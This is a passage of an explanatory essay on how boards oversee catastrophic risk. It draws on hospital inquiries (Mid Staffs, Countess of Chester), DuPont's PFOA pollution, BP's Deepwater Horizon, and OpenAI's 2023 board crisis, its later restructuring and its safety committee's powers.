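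Francis found that the board had focused on balancing the budget, meeting national waiting-time targets and becoming a foundation trust, a status that gave hospitals more freedom from central control. In 2006–07 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts. Each of these goals had a number or a deadline, and officials outside the hospital constantly asked about them.

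These figures did not show whether nurses had time to feed patients. Non-executive directors tended to treat ward conditions as an operational matter for managers, and they mostly saw complaints as totals, without the alarming details. The figures they did see were also unreliable. One nurse testified that staff had falsified emergency department waiting times to meet the four-hour target.

The board had several warnings. The trust's official rating fell from three stars to none in 2004. In 2007 outside surgeons described its surgical department as dysfunctional. That April an outside analysis estimated that deaths were 27% higher than expected for the kind of patients the trust treated, and its leaders blamed this mainly on errors in how staff had recorded patients' illnesses.

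Checking for recording errors was reasonable, since they do distort such comparisons. Francis also concluded that the statistics couldn't show how many deaths were avoidable. But the directors could have tested the explanation by reading the complaints or walking around the wards. The trust became a foundation trust in February 2008, and the health regulator opened its investigation the next month.

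### The Countess of Chester

Juries convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in northwest England, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. Lady Justice Thirlwall led a public inquiry into how the hospital had responded to the deaths and to doctors' suspicions. The inquiry took Letby's guilt as given (The Irish Times, *Lucy Letby report*, 2026). Parliament received the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* on September 15, 2026.

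The board didn't routinely receive information about deaths in the neonatal unit in 2015–16. According to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, managers didn't record the deaths in the hospital's risk register until July 2016, a year after the problem had become apparent. When they did, they scored the risk to the hospital's reputation above the risk to patients.

On July 14, 2016, the board met to discuss the deaths. The attendance list in the minutes includes the chairman, five non-executive directors and seven executives (Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, *Extra-ordinary Board of Directors (Private)*, 2016). Consultant doctors had already told executives that they suspected Letby. Moritz (2024), who covered the inquiry for the BBC, described their suspicions as the "elephant in the room" at the meeting.

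*The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) gives the fullest account of the board's part. Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, writes that the directors appear to have accepted the executives' plan, which did not involve the police. One non-executive director objected and told the nursing director that Letby would be a risk to patients even under supervision. The others seem to have sided with the chairman. Managers moved Letby to office work that month, but the hospital didn't contact the police until May 2017.

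The former chairman later accepted that the hospital had failed to keep babies safe. Smith reports in *Letby hospital boss accepts 'failure' over babies' deaths* that he also apologized to the doctors in 2017 for not stepping in sooner.

No board member stood to profit from keeping quiet, but the inquiry found that senior managers' worry about the hospital's reputation contributed to the long delay in calling the police. People who run an organization can become protective of it without owning it. An unpaid trustee who is proud of her hospital, or has spent years raising money for it, may also find bad news about it hard to believe.

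The inquiry concluded that earlier action could have prevented three deaths and seven attacks, according to Channel 4 News' *How Lucy Letby's hospital could have prevented some baby deaths*. That estimate depends on Letby's guilt. Her barrister argues that the inquiry started from a false premise, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send convictions back to the Court of Appeal, is examining her case. The finding about what reached the board would stand even if the courts overturned the convictions. The directors needed to know that more babies than usual were dying, whether from attacks, poor care or natural causes.

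Ham criticizes the Thirlwall inquiry for being too lenient with the board. Its proposals on accountability mostly concern managers, although the NHS code of governance makes directors responsible for failures in care, and both the Francis inquiry and an earlier inquiry into a hospital in Bristol had criticized boards.

The police are still investigating possible corporate manslaughter by the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* sets out the government's first steps, including plans to bar senior managers who fail in their duties. The government has yet to respond to the report in full.

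### Why money gets attention when nobody profits

Directors with no financial stake have one less source of bias, but evidence from hospitals suggests that they still focus on money and targets when these are easier to see than harm.

A hospital that overspends by £2 million knows it within weeks, and the figure means the same thing to everyone. Deaths are harder to interpret. Suppose 100 neonatal units are equally good, and each expects three deaths a year. Luck alone would produce these results:

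| Deaths in a year | Chance at any one unit | Units out of 100, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 18 |
| 6 or more | 8% | 8 |
| 8 or more | 1.2% | About 1 |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | About 1 every nine years |

A hospital unit where deaths double from three to six in a year may have done nothing wrong, since good units will sometimes see that many by chance. A manager who tells the board that a rise could be chance is therefore often right, and directors who have heard this several times will probably accept it again. The count can be a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show why patients died. Doctors and nurses on the unit may know more about that, but directors rarely talk to them.

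Outside pressure widens the difference. Funders and regulators ask about budgets and waiting times every month, so managers prepare those figures carefully and put them first on the agenda. According to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37*, Chester's non-executive directors included accountants and people from business, and the hospital's annual reports strongly emphasized finance.

Financial incentives also influence managers at nonprofit hospitals. Glenn (2026), in *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care*, studied US nonprofit hospitals that could earn more by scoring well on quality. Hospitals led by executives without clinical training responded more strongly to these payments than those led by clinicians. Such payments can bring quality to a board's attention by tying it to revenue, but only the aspects of quality that are measured.

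### What the better boards did

Boards can make patient harm easier to see, most simply by setting aside regular time to discuss it. Jha and Epstein's survey linked board attention to quality with better results. The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room* reports that hospitals with higher quality are twice as likely to emphasize it when evaluating their chief executive. Ham recommends a board committee on quality but says it must be well led.

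*How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* (Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed picture, based on 15 English health care organizations. The boards with the most developed approach made quality an explicit priority, used data to improve care as well as to satisfy regulators, and engaged with staff and patients. Clinical leaders on the board seemed to make this easier. The study is small and observational, so it doesn't show that copying these boards would save lives. A trial that trained randomly chosen boards would provide better evidence.

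A board also needs data that executives haven't filtered. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends that every hospital with a neonatal unit name someone to keep its death data up to date and report to the board at least every six months, or immediately if the data require action. It also recommends that all hospital trusts monitor the deaths of babies and children at board level by March 31, 2027. Directors would receive these reports much like an audit committee receives reports from its outside auditor, although the person reporting would still work for the hospital.

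Ham wants non-executive directors to visit the services they oversee and be accessible to staff. They typically work three to four days a month, more than the 250 hours a year assumed earlier for a company director, but he says they still rely on executives for information and advice. They rely on executives less when consultants can speak to them without going through the chief executive.

Ham also wants non-executives with clinical expertise, because most have none and may struggle to challenge doctors and nurses. Clinical knowledge on the board didn't help at Chester. The chief executive had trained as a nurse, but he, the medical director and the nursing director were all unwilling to take the consultants' concerns seriously. The one non-executive known to have objected was a former local authority chief executive. A director with clinical expertise is more useful if she doesn't report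 to the people whose judgment she may have to question.

Thirlwall reviewed three decades of similar recommendations from earlier inquiries and found that the NHS had not carried out most of them. She wants the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, to start auditing whether hospitals and other NHS bodies act on inquiries' recommendations, with a target date of September 2027.

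## Risks that board studies measure and catastrophic harm to outsiders

When a hospital board fails, patients suffer, and researchers can count the deaths and infections. Studies of company boards mostly count money that shareholders or lenders lose. A finding that independent directors "reduce risk" usually refers to one of these measures:

| Measure | What it records | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
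| Share price volatility | How much the share price moves from day to day | Shareholders |
| Tail loss | The average loss on the worst trading days, such as the worst 5% | Shareholders |
| Z-score | How far a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its equity | Shareholders, then creditors and the deposit insurer |
| Bad loans | The share of a bank's loans that borrowers have stopped repaying | Shareholders, then creditors and the deposit insurer |
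| Restatements | Corrections to accounts that the company has already published | Investors who relied on the wrong figures |
| Lawsuits | Claims against the company, often by its own shareholders | Mostly shareholders; outsiders only if they sue |

None of these figures would change if a factory slowly poisoned its neighbors and nobody found out. The penalty database that Eugster and colleagues used comes closer to measuring such harm, but a fine can be tiny compared with the harm or come decades later.

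Shareholders' losses are a useful guide to harm to outsiders when both groups suffer together. They often do, since an oil spill that ruins a coast also hurts the share price. Shareholders' losses are a poorer guide when the harm is larger than the company can pay for, or when the company expects never to pay.

### A launch that loyal directors should approve

In a higher-stakes version of the earlier launch example, a company worth $10 billion can launch a product that has a 99% chance of adding $1 billion to its value. The product also has a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $1 trillion of uncompensated harm to other people.

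| | Success (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Gain $1 billion | Lose $10 billion | Gain $0.89 billion |
| Everyone else | Nothing | Lose $1 trillion | Lose $10 billion |
| Society as a whole | Gain $1 billion | Lose $1.01 trillion | Lose about $9.1 billion |

A director who is fully loyal to the shareholders votes yes even if she has no ties to management, has read every test result and understands the 1%. Her independence doesn't help, because the executives' bias isn't the problem.

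Shareholders can't lose more than the $10 billion their company is worth, so they would still expect to gain $0.89 billion if the disaster did $10 trillion of harm instead of $1 trillion. With $1 trillion of harm, the launch has a positive expected value for shareholders if the chance of disaster is below about 9%, but for society only if it is below about 0.1%. An independent director would therefore block a launch with a 20% chance of disaster, which an executive with stock options might want to approve. But she would approve launches with a chance of disaster between 0.1% and 9%, which society should refuse.

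A real director might still vote no, and the business judgment rule would probably protect her. But her duty to shareholders gives her no reason to vote no, and they can replace her.

Investors who own shares in many companies might also want her to vote no. If half of the $1 trillion fell on other companies they owned, they would expect to lose $5 billion on those companies to gain at most $0.89 billion from hers. A director who considered her shareholders' whole portfolios would protect some outsiders, though not people who own no shares. But directors normally ask what is good for their own company.

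### DuPont and a pollutant that was cheap to control

For six decades the chemical company DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon non-stick coating at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the surrounding environment. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to work out whether the pollution had made financial sense for DuPont's shareholders.

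In 1981 DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical PFOA. Two of the babies had birth defects affecting their eyes and nostrils, and DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit. By 1984 its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. DuPont did not warn the public authorities or the people living nearby.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water around the plant and found PFOA in it. That May the heads of the company's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and pay to reduce the emissions, or keep using it and do nothing. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to keep using it and do nothing about the emissions, and production more than doubled.

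Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, converting later sums into their value in 1984:

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Building and running an incinerator to control the emissions | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of people living nearby | At least $369 million |
| Legal sanctions that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

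The estimate of harm is deliberately low, since it covers only six diseases among 70,000 people and leaves out environmental damage. Even so, it is about twenty times the cost of the incinerator, so reducing the emissions was clearly right for society.

Building the incinerator was in the shareholders' interest only if DuPont's chance of being caught was above about 19%. At 10%, the expected sanctions were $10 million, and it was cheaper to pollute.

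The sanctions look small because they came late. DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in total, but the largest payment, a $670 million settlement, came in 2017. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales used, that settlement was worth about $31 million in 1984.

They can't know what odds of getting caught the executives assumed, but they think the odds were below 19%. Companies were hiding a great deal at the time. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies a partial amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. DuPont's pollution came to light only after a farming family lost its cattle and hired a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. The lawyer noticed a single mention of PFOA in tens of thousands of documents.

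Some of the executives may have sincerely believed that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. A memo about the 1984 meeting recorded that as the consensus, but Shapira and Zingales point out that it left out key details that others in the company knew. Their 19% figure ignores damage to DuPont's reputation. With that damage included, the incinerator would have been worth its cost at a lower chance of detection.

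Executives made the decision, but the board had little reason to overrule it. In 1984 every DuPont director outside the pay committee belonged to a bonus plan linked to the company's earnings, and many of the non-executive directors were former executives. Independent directors would not have had those ties, but if they were loyal to the shareholders, they would have faced the same figures. In the 2017 version of the paper, also called *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales ruled out bad governance as an explanation.

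Concern for reputation didn't help either. By the time the news came out, the people involved in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Most board research would also have missed the harm. The government fines that Shapira and Zingales list came in 1997 and 2005, and the 2017 settlement was with private citizens, so a study of government penalties from 2007 to 2020, like the one by Eugster and colleagues, would have included none of them.

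### Social performance scores

Many studies try to measure how companies treat outsiders by their corporate social responsibility, which covers matters such as pollution, working conditions and community relations. Most find that companies with more independent boards score better. Velte (2026), in *Board Independence and Corporate Social Responsibility*, reviewed 167 studies and counted 103 positive results, 32 negative and 42 not significant. (These add up to 177, so some studies may have been counted twice.) Velte reports that *Firms' Board Independence and Corporate Social Performance*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 87 studies by Ortas and colleagues, also found a positive link.

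Counting results in this way gives a small study the same weight as a large one and does not measure the size of the effect. A more serious problem is that many of the studies measure what companies report rather than what they do. Of Velte's 167 studies, 109 looked at companies' reporting on social responsibility and only 58 at their performance. In the meta-analysis, 52 of the 87 studies used self-reported measures of social performance. An independent board may make a company publish a longer report on its emissions without making it emit less.

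For this reason, Velte separates reporting ("talk") from performance ("walk"). Single-country studies linked independence to better reporting in both richer and poorer countries, but to better performance mainly in members of the OECD (mostly developed democracies), where 19 of 26 studies found a positive link. Studies that covered several countries had mixed results on performance, with 13 positive, 8 negative and 6 not significant.

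Endogeneity is also a problem, because a company that cares about its public image may both publish sustainability reports and appoint independent directors. Velte found that 102 of the 167 studies did not check for this. The natural experiment by Chintrakarn and colleagues, in which companies cut back on social responsibility, and the penalties counted by Eugster and colleagues both suggest the opposite relationship.

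Even an accurate score for social performance might miss a catastrophic risk. DuPont scored highly on environmental and governance measures between 1984 and 2017.

### What reached BP's safety committee

BP's shareholders, unlike DuPont's, lost money soon after a disaster, so even a director who cared only about shareholders had a strong reason to prevent it. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. BP's shares lost more than 48% of their value in about two months, and the company later agreed to an $18.7 billion settlement with the US government.

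BP's board also had a committee on safety, ethics and the environment, which had received a warning. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City had killed 15 people. An independent panel then found "significant process safety issues" at all five of BP's American refineries, according to ProPublica's *Years of Internal BP Probes Warned That Neglect Could Lead to Accidents*. The panel described a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

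According to Claims Journal's *U.S. Regulator* (2007), the head of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, said BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and other information on risk. Her statement leaves open whether the directors never received the information or received it and did not act on it.

The agency asked BP to appoint a non-executive director with experience in refineries and process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks). BP instead hired an outside expert to advise the board, expanded the committee's role and began sending it quarterly safety figures in a document called the Orange Book.

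The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that these figures were limited. None of the committee's independent members had a background in offshore drilling, so they might have had to rely on BP's employees to learn what was missing. The following month, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) nevertheless accepted BP's measures at its refineries as an adequate alternative to the agency's earlier recommendation.

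Much of the information that BP and its drilling contractor, Transocean, published concerned personal safety, meaning injuries such as falls, which are common enough to measure every year. BP's rate of recordable injuries fell from 0.43 in 2008 to 0.34 in 2009, and its chief executive cited this as progress in his letter to shareholders. But an injury rate can fall while the risk of a blowout rises, because the two have different causes.

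In 2009, Transocean based 20% of its bonus formula on safety, measured by injuries and dropped objects, and 70% on financial results. In 2010, the year its Deepwater Horizon rig sank, the company announced that by these measures it had had its best year ever for safety. Its board's safety committee met once that year, and its audit committee met 17 times.

A board can also miss a danger that someone has already written down. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board compares BP with Pike River, a New Zealand coal mine that exploded in 2010. An insurer's survey had warned of a methane explosion, but the directors didn't know about the warning. None of them had experience in underground coal mining.

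Evidence about what BP's directors knew is limited, and the agency relied mainly on public records for its account of the board. Harvard Business Review's *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball* criticizes the main national inquiry into the spill for barely mentioning the board's role. A drilling expert on the committee may not have prevented the accident, which depended on decisions made on the rig. The evidence better supports improving the information the board receives than adding any particular director.

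### Why counting disasters can't settle the question

The most direct test would be to compare how often disasters happen at companies with and without independent boards. Suppose independent boards halve the chance of a disaster, from 1% a year to 0.5%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this if it is true, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if boards make no difference. She measures her data in company-years, so ten companies observed for five years give her 50. In each group she needs roughly:

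n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks without and with independent boards, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power and a 5% significance level. She would need about 4,700 company-years in each group, or 235 companies followed for 20 years. She would expect about 47 disasters in one group and half as many in the other.

| Yearly risk without independent boards | Yearly risk with them | Company-years needed in each group |
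|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.75% | 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |

These numbers hold only if chance decided which companies got independent boards. Since companies choose their boards, a real study would need more data or a natural experiment that affected thousands of companies. For disasters that could do $1 trillion of harm, collecting the data would mean waiting for them to happen, which nobody would want.

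A record without disasters is limited evidence that a company's risk is low. A company with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. At 3% a year, the chance is still about 5%, so 100 company-years without a disaster can't rule out an annual risk of about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. For a young company, ten years without a disaster can't rule out an annual risk of about 26%.

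Studying near misses, as in the last row of the table, may be more practical. They happen far more often than disasters, so 200 company-years in each group could be enough. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists several that drilling companies could report, such as overdue inspections, problems with safety barriers, and kicks, when fluid unexpectedly enters a well. But near misses are useful only if they share causes with the disaster, and BP's injury rate shows that a frequent, well-measured event may not.

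### What carries over to catastrophic risk

The effect sizes in the earlier studies don't apply to catastrophic harm to outsiders. For example, the drop in volatility that Jiraporn and Lee found can't be converted into a drop in the chance of a catastrophe, which may never have happened before and may mostly harm people who own no shares.

The effect of board independence on one group is a poor guide to its effect on another, because even the direction could differ. If independent directors make a timid chief executive take more risk, that may benefit shareholders and harm people outside the company. In the 2008 crisis, banks with more independent boards raised more capital, which hurt their shareholders but protected creditors.

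The mechanisms behind the measured effects carry over to catastrophic harm to outsiders better than the effects themselves do, because the mechanisms don't depend on who gets hurt. An executive has the same reason to hide a failed test from a strict board whether the product is a mortgage or a chemical. A founder who can dismiss a director for disagreeing about pay can also do so when the disagreement is about safety.

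Owning shares may make a mutual fund director more careful, but at a company like DuPont it gives her part of the profit from harming outsiders. Directors should bear some of the losses they oversee, or at least not profit from causing them.

Evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from settings where the losses were financial, and nobody has shown that fixing the mechanisms prevents catastrophes. But outsiders can examine them before anything goes wrong. They can ask whether safety results reach the directors without passing through the executives, who can remove the directors, and whether the directors' legal duties extend to people outside the company. At BP, they could have asked why the committee's figures contained so little about blowouts.

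## OpenAI's nonprofit board and safety committee

OpenAI's board once seemed to solve DuPont's problem, because its directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to shareholders and most of them held no equity. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

### A charity in control of a company

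OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people's abilities across all subjects, benefits humanity. Building it cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay staff partly in equity. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and any profit above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

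The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no seat on the board.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three members from outside OpenAI were Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

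The three outsiders held no equity, and neither did Altman, at least directly, so the majority without equity included the executive the board was supposed to oversee. Sutskever had a stake, which he estimated in 2026 to be worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The outsiders had only three of the six votes, so they needed his vote to dismiss Altman.

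### What the directors knew

The board said it removed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

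Some of this came up again under oath in 2026, when OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

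Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, responded in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Few people at OpenAI expected it to become a sensation. But if that is why nobody told the board about it, the directors still depended on managers to guess which events mattered.

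OpenAI's outside directors knew enough to distrust Altman partly because insiders helped them. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence before the dismissal (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Wells Fargo's directors had no insider helping them this way. Boards can't count on such help, and Sutskever stopped supporting the dismissal within days.

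### Why they acted, and why it failed

Most directors in the earlier studies had reasons to keep quiet. These three directors owned no shares, and they dismissed a celebrated chief executive while employees were preparing to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. This fits the idea that overseers without equity find it easier to object. But it is one case, and Toner also had a personal grievance. She said that Altman had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that he thought criticized OpenAI.

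The vote to remove Altman was valid, but the directors could not make it last. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever said he regretted his part in the removal, and he also signed the letter.

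The directors had not lined up a lasting successor to Altman. They named Murati interim chief executive on the Friday and replaced her on the Sunday with Emmett Shear, an entrepreneur from outside the company. Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her and others, but she still wanted OpenAI to keep him.

The directors also refused to give staff or investors any detail about what Altman had done. Employees with savings tied up in OpenAI shares had little reason to trust three people they had probably never met. Toner later said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. They may have been right, but they could not win over staff, Microsoft and a successor without telling them in advance, and any board that can dismiss a popular founder only by surprise will have the same problem.

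### The outside review and the trial

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

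Toner and McCauley objected, saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable at a company building such powerful technology. Two months later they wrote in *The Economist* that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and called for government regulation.

When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they were not trying to stop a particular dangerous product, so we can learn little from the firing about how well directors without equity judge risk. But directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either, because most of what they know about it comes through him. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former safety employee Rosie Campbell made a similar point about a model that had not gone through the company's safety review.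 She said the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for when the technology became more powerful (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*).

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that a board can't accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misstates whether one was required, even if the model turns out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts.

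Musk, who now runs a competing AI company, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, but no court has decided whether it did. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The case is heading to appeal with its main claims untested, according to Bloomberg Law. The testimony was given under oath, but no judge or jury has ruled on the competing accounts of Altman's dealings with the board.

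### The structure since October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. OpenAI instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

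The foundation owns about 26% of the company, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports. Its control comes from a separate class of shares that carries the right to choose the directors. These are the main conditions for the restructuring in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

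- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the foundation's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even of a model that has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
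- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one other foundation director must serve only on the foundation's board.
- The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The rule on safety decisions removes the legal duty that would have made DuPont's directors reject the incinerator. A director who voted against a profitable launch because it endangered the public would be doing what the company's charter requires. Shareholders could not claim that she had neglected their interests, and she could not cite those interests as a reason to approve the launch.

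The memorandum with California also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the board decide whether outside interests could compromise a director's judgment. The stock exchanges' rules share this weakness. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, points out in a September 2026 review that the two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

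### Nearly the same people on both boards

The foundation is supposed to control the company, but for most of the first year after the restructuring, every foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Altman sits on both boards, and Taylor chairs both.

A director who sits on both boards has to represent the mission on one and help run a business on the other. She would also have to admit a mistake to remove herself. The agreements require these directors to take annual training on their duties, which seems a weak remedy.

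In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led research on aligning AI with human intentions at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit that studies the same problem, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. In his government job, he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

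Christiano's appointment may help with outside directors' lack of technical knowledge and their reluctance to criticize. He has said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026)). He also appears to fill the second foundation-only seat, a month before the deadline. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could be read as someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's version has no such wording.

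Four of the five questions about an overseer's power show what has changed since 2023, and what hasn't:

| | Nonprofit board in 2023 | Safety and Security Committee now |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The board itself | The foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board |
| Who removes? | A majority of the board | The foundation's board |
| Who can rewrite the rules? | The board | The foundation's board, but it must give California's attorney general advance notice |
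| Who can leave with the business? | Altman, with most of the staff | Probably still Altman |

The notice requirement is an improvement because it gives an outside authority the chance to object before anyone weakens the committee. The last row matters less for a committee that delays a product than for a board that dismisses a chief executive, because employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over a month's delay. They might do so over a long series of delays.

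### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and Altman was one of its first members. He left in September, when OpenAI made the committee an independent board committee with the power to delay releases. The committee had four members when the attorneys general finished their review.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal staff group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The safety committee can overrule that decision.

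The committee has more power if OpenAI needs its approval for a release than if it may only stop one. When approval is required, a member who hasn't seen the test results can hold up the launch by waiting for them, whereas if the committee can only object, a launch goes ahead whenever the members are busy, uninformed or unsure. California's memorandum calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right", which sounds like the stronger power. OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain notes that the company hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

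The best evidence of how this works in practice comes from Kolter. A week after the 2025 agreements, he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*). In May 2026, he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that it had delayed a model many other times by asking for more data before its "final review". He said nobody had pushed back.

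The committee seems more active than the Israeli boards, whose minutes show that they seldom asked for more information. Kolter also mentioned a final review, which suggests that the committee examines important models before release instead of waiting for someone to raise a concern. But he didn't say which models it had delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

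### A rich foundation and a director with no shares

During the trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers put the foundation's stake in the company at $200 billion. The directors don't own that stake, so a foundation director with no shares of her own gains nothing personally when the share price rises. The foundation does gain, and it wants money for its grants.

Suppose a launch has a 99% chance of adding 5% to OpenAI's value and a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of harm to other people. Success would make the foundation $10 billion richer and disaster would cost it $200 billion, so its expected gain is $7.9 billion, while the expected harm to everyone else is $100 billion. A director would vote for the launch if she saw her job as protecting the foundation's endowment, but against it if she saw her job as protecting the people the foundation exists to benefit.

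Directors can also see the financial cost of caution. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation $2 billion, about twice what it planned in March 2026 to spend on grants over the next year. Foundation directors, like unpaid hospital trustees, could easily focus on the money.

The 2025 conditions should keep directors from weighing the foundation's financial stake in safety decisions, since they bar directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on those questions and the foundation is a stockholder. But a director could reason that an extra $10 billion for medical research counts as benefiting humanity. The foundation could reduce this temptation by selling some of its ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere. It shouldn't lose control by doing so, because its power to choose directors comes from a separate class of shares.

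Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that because so many directors sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Taylor gave critics another reason to worry when he testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company.

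### The committee and the events of 2026

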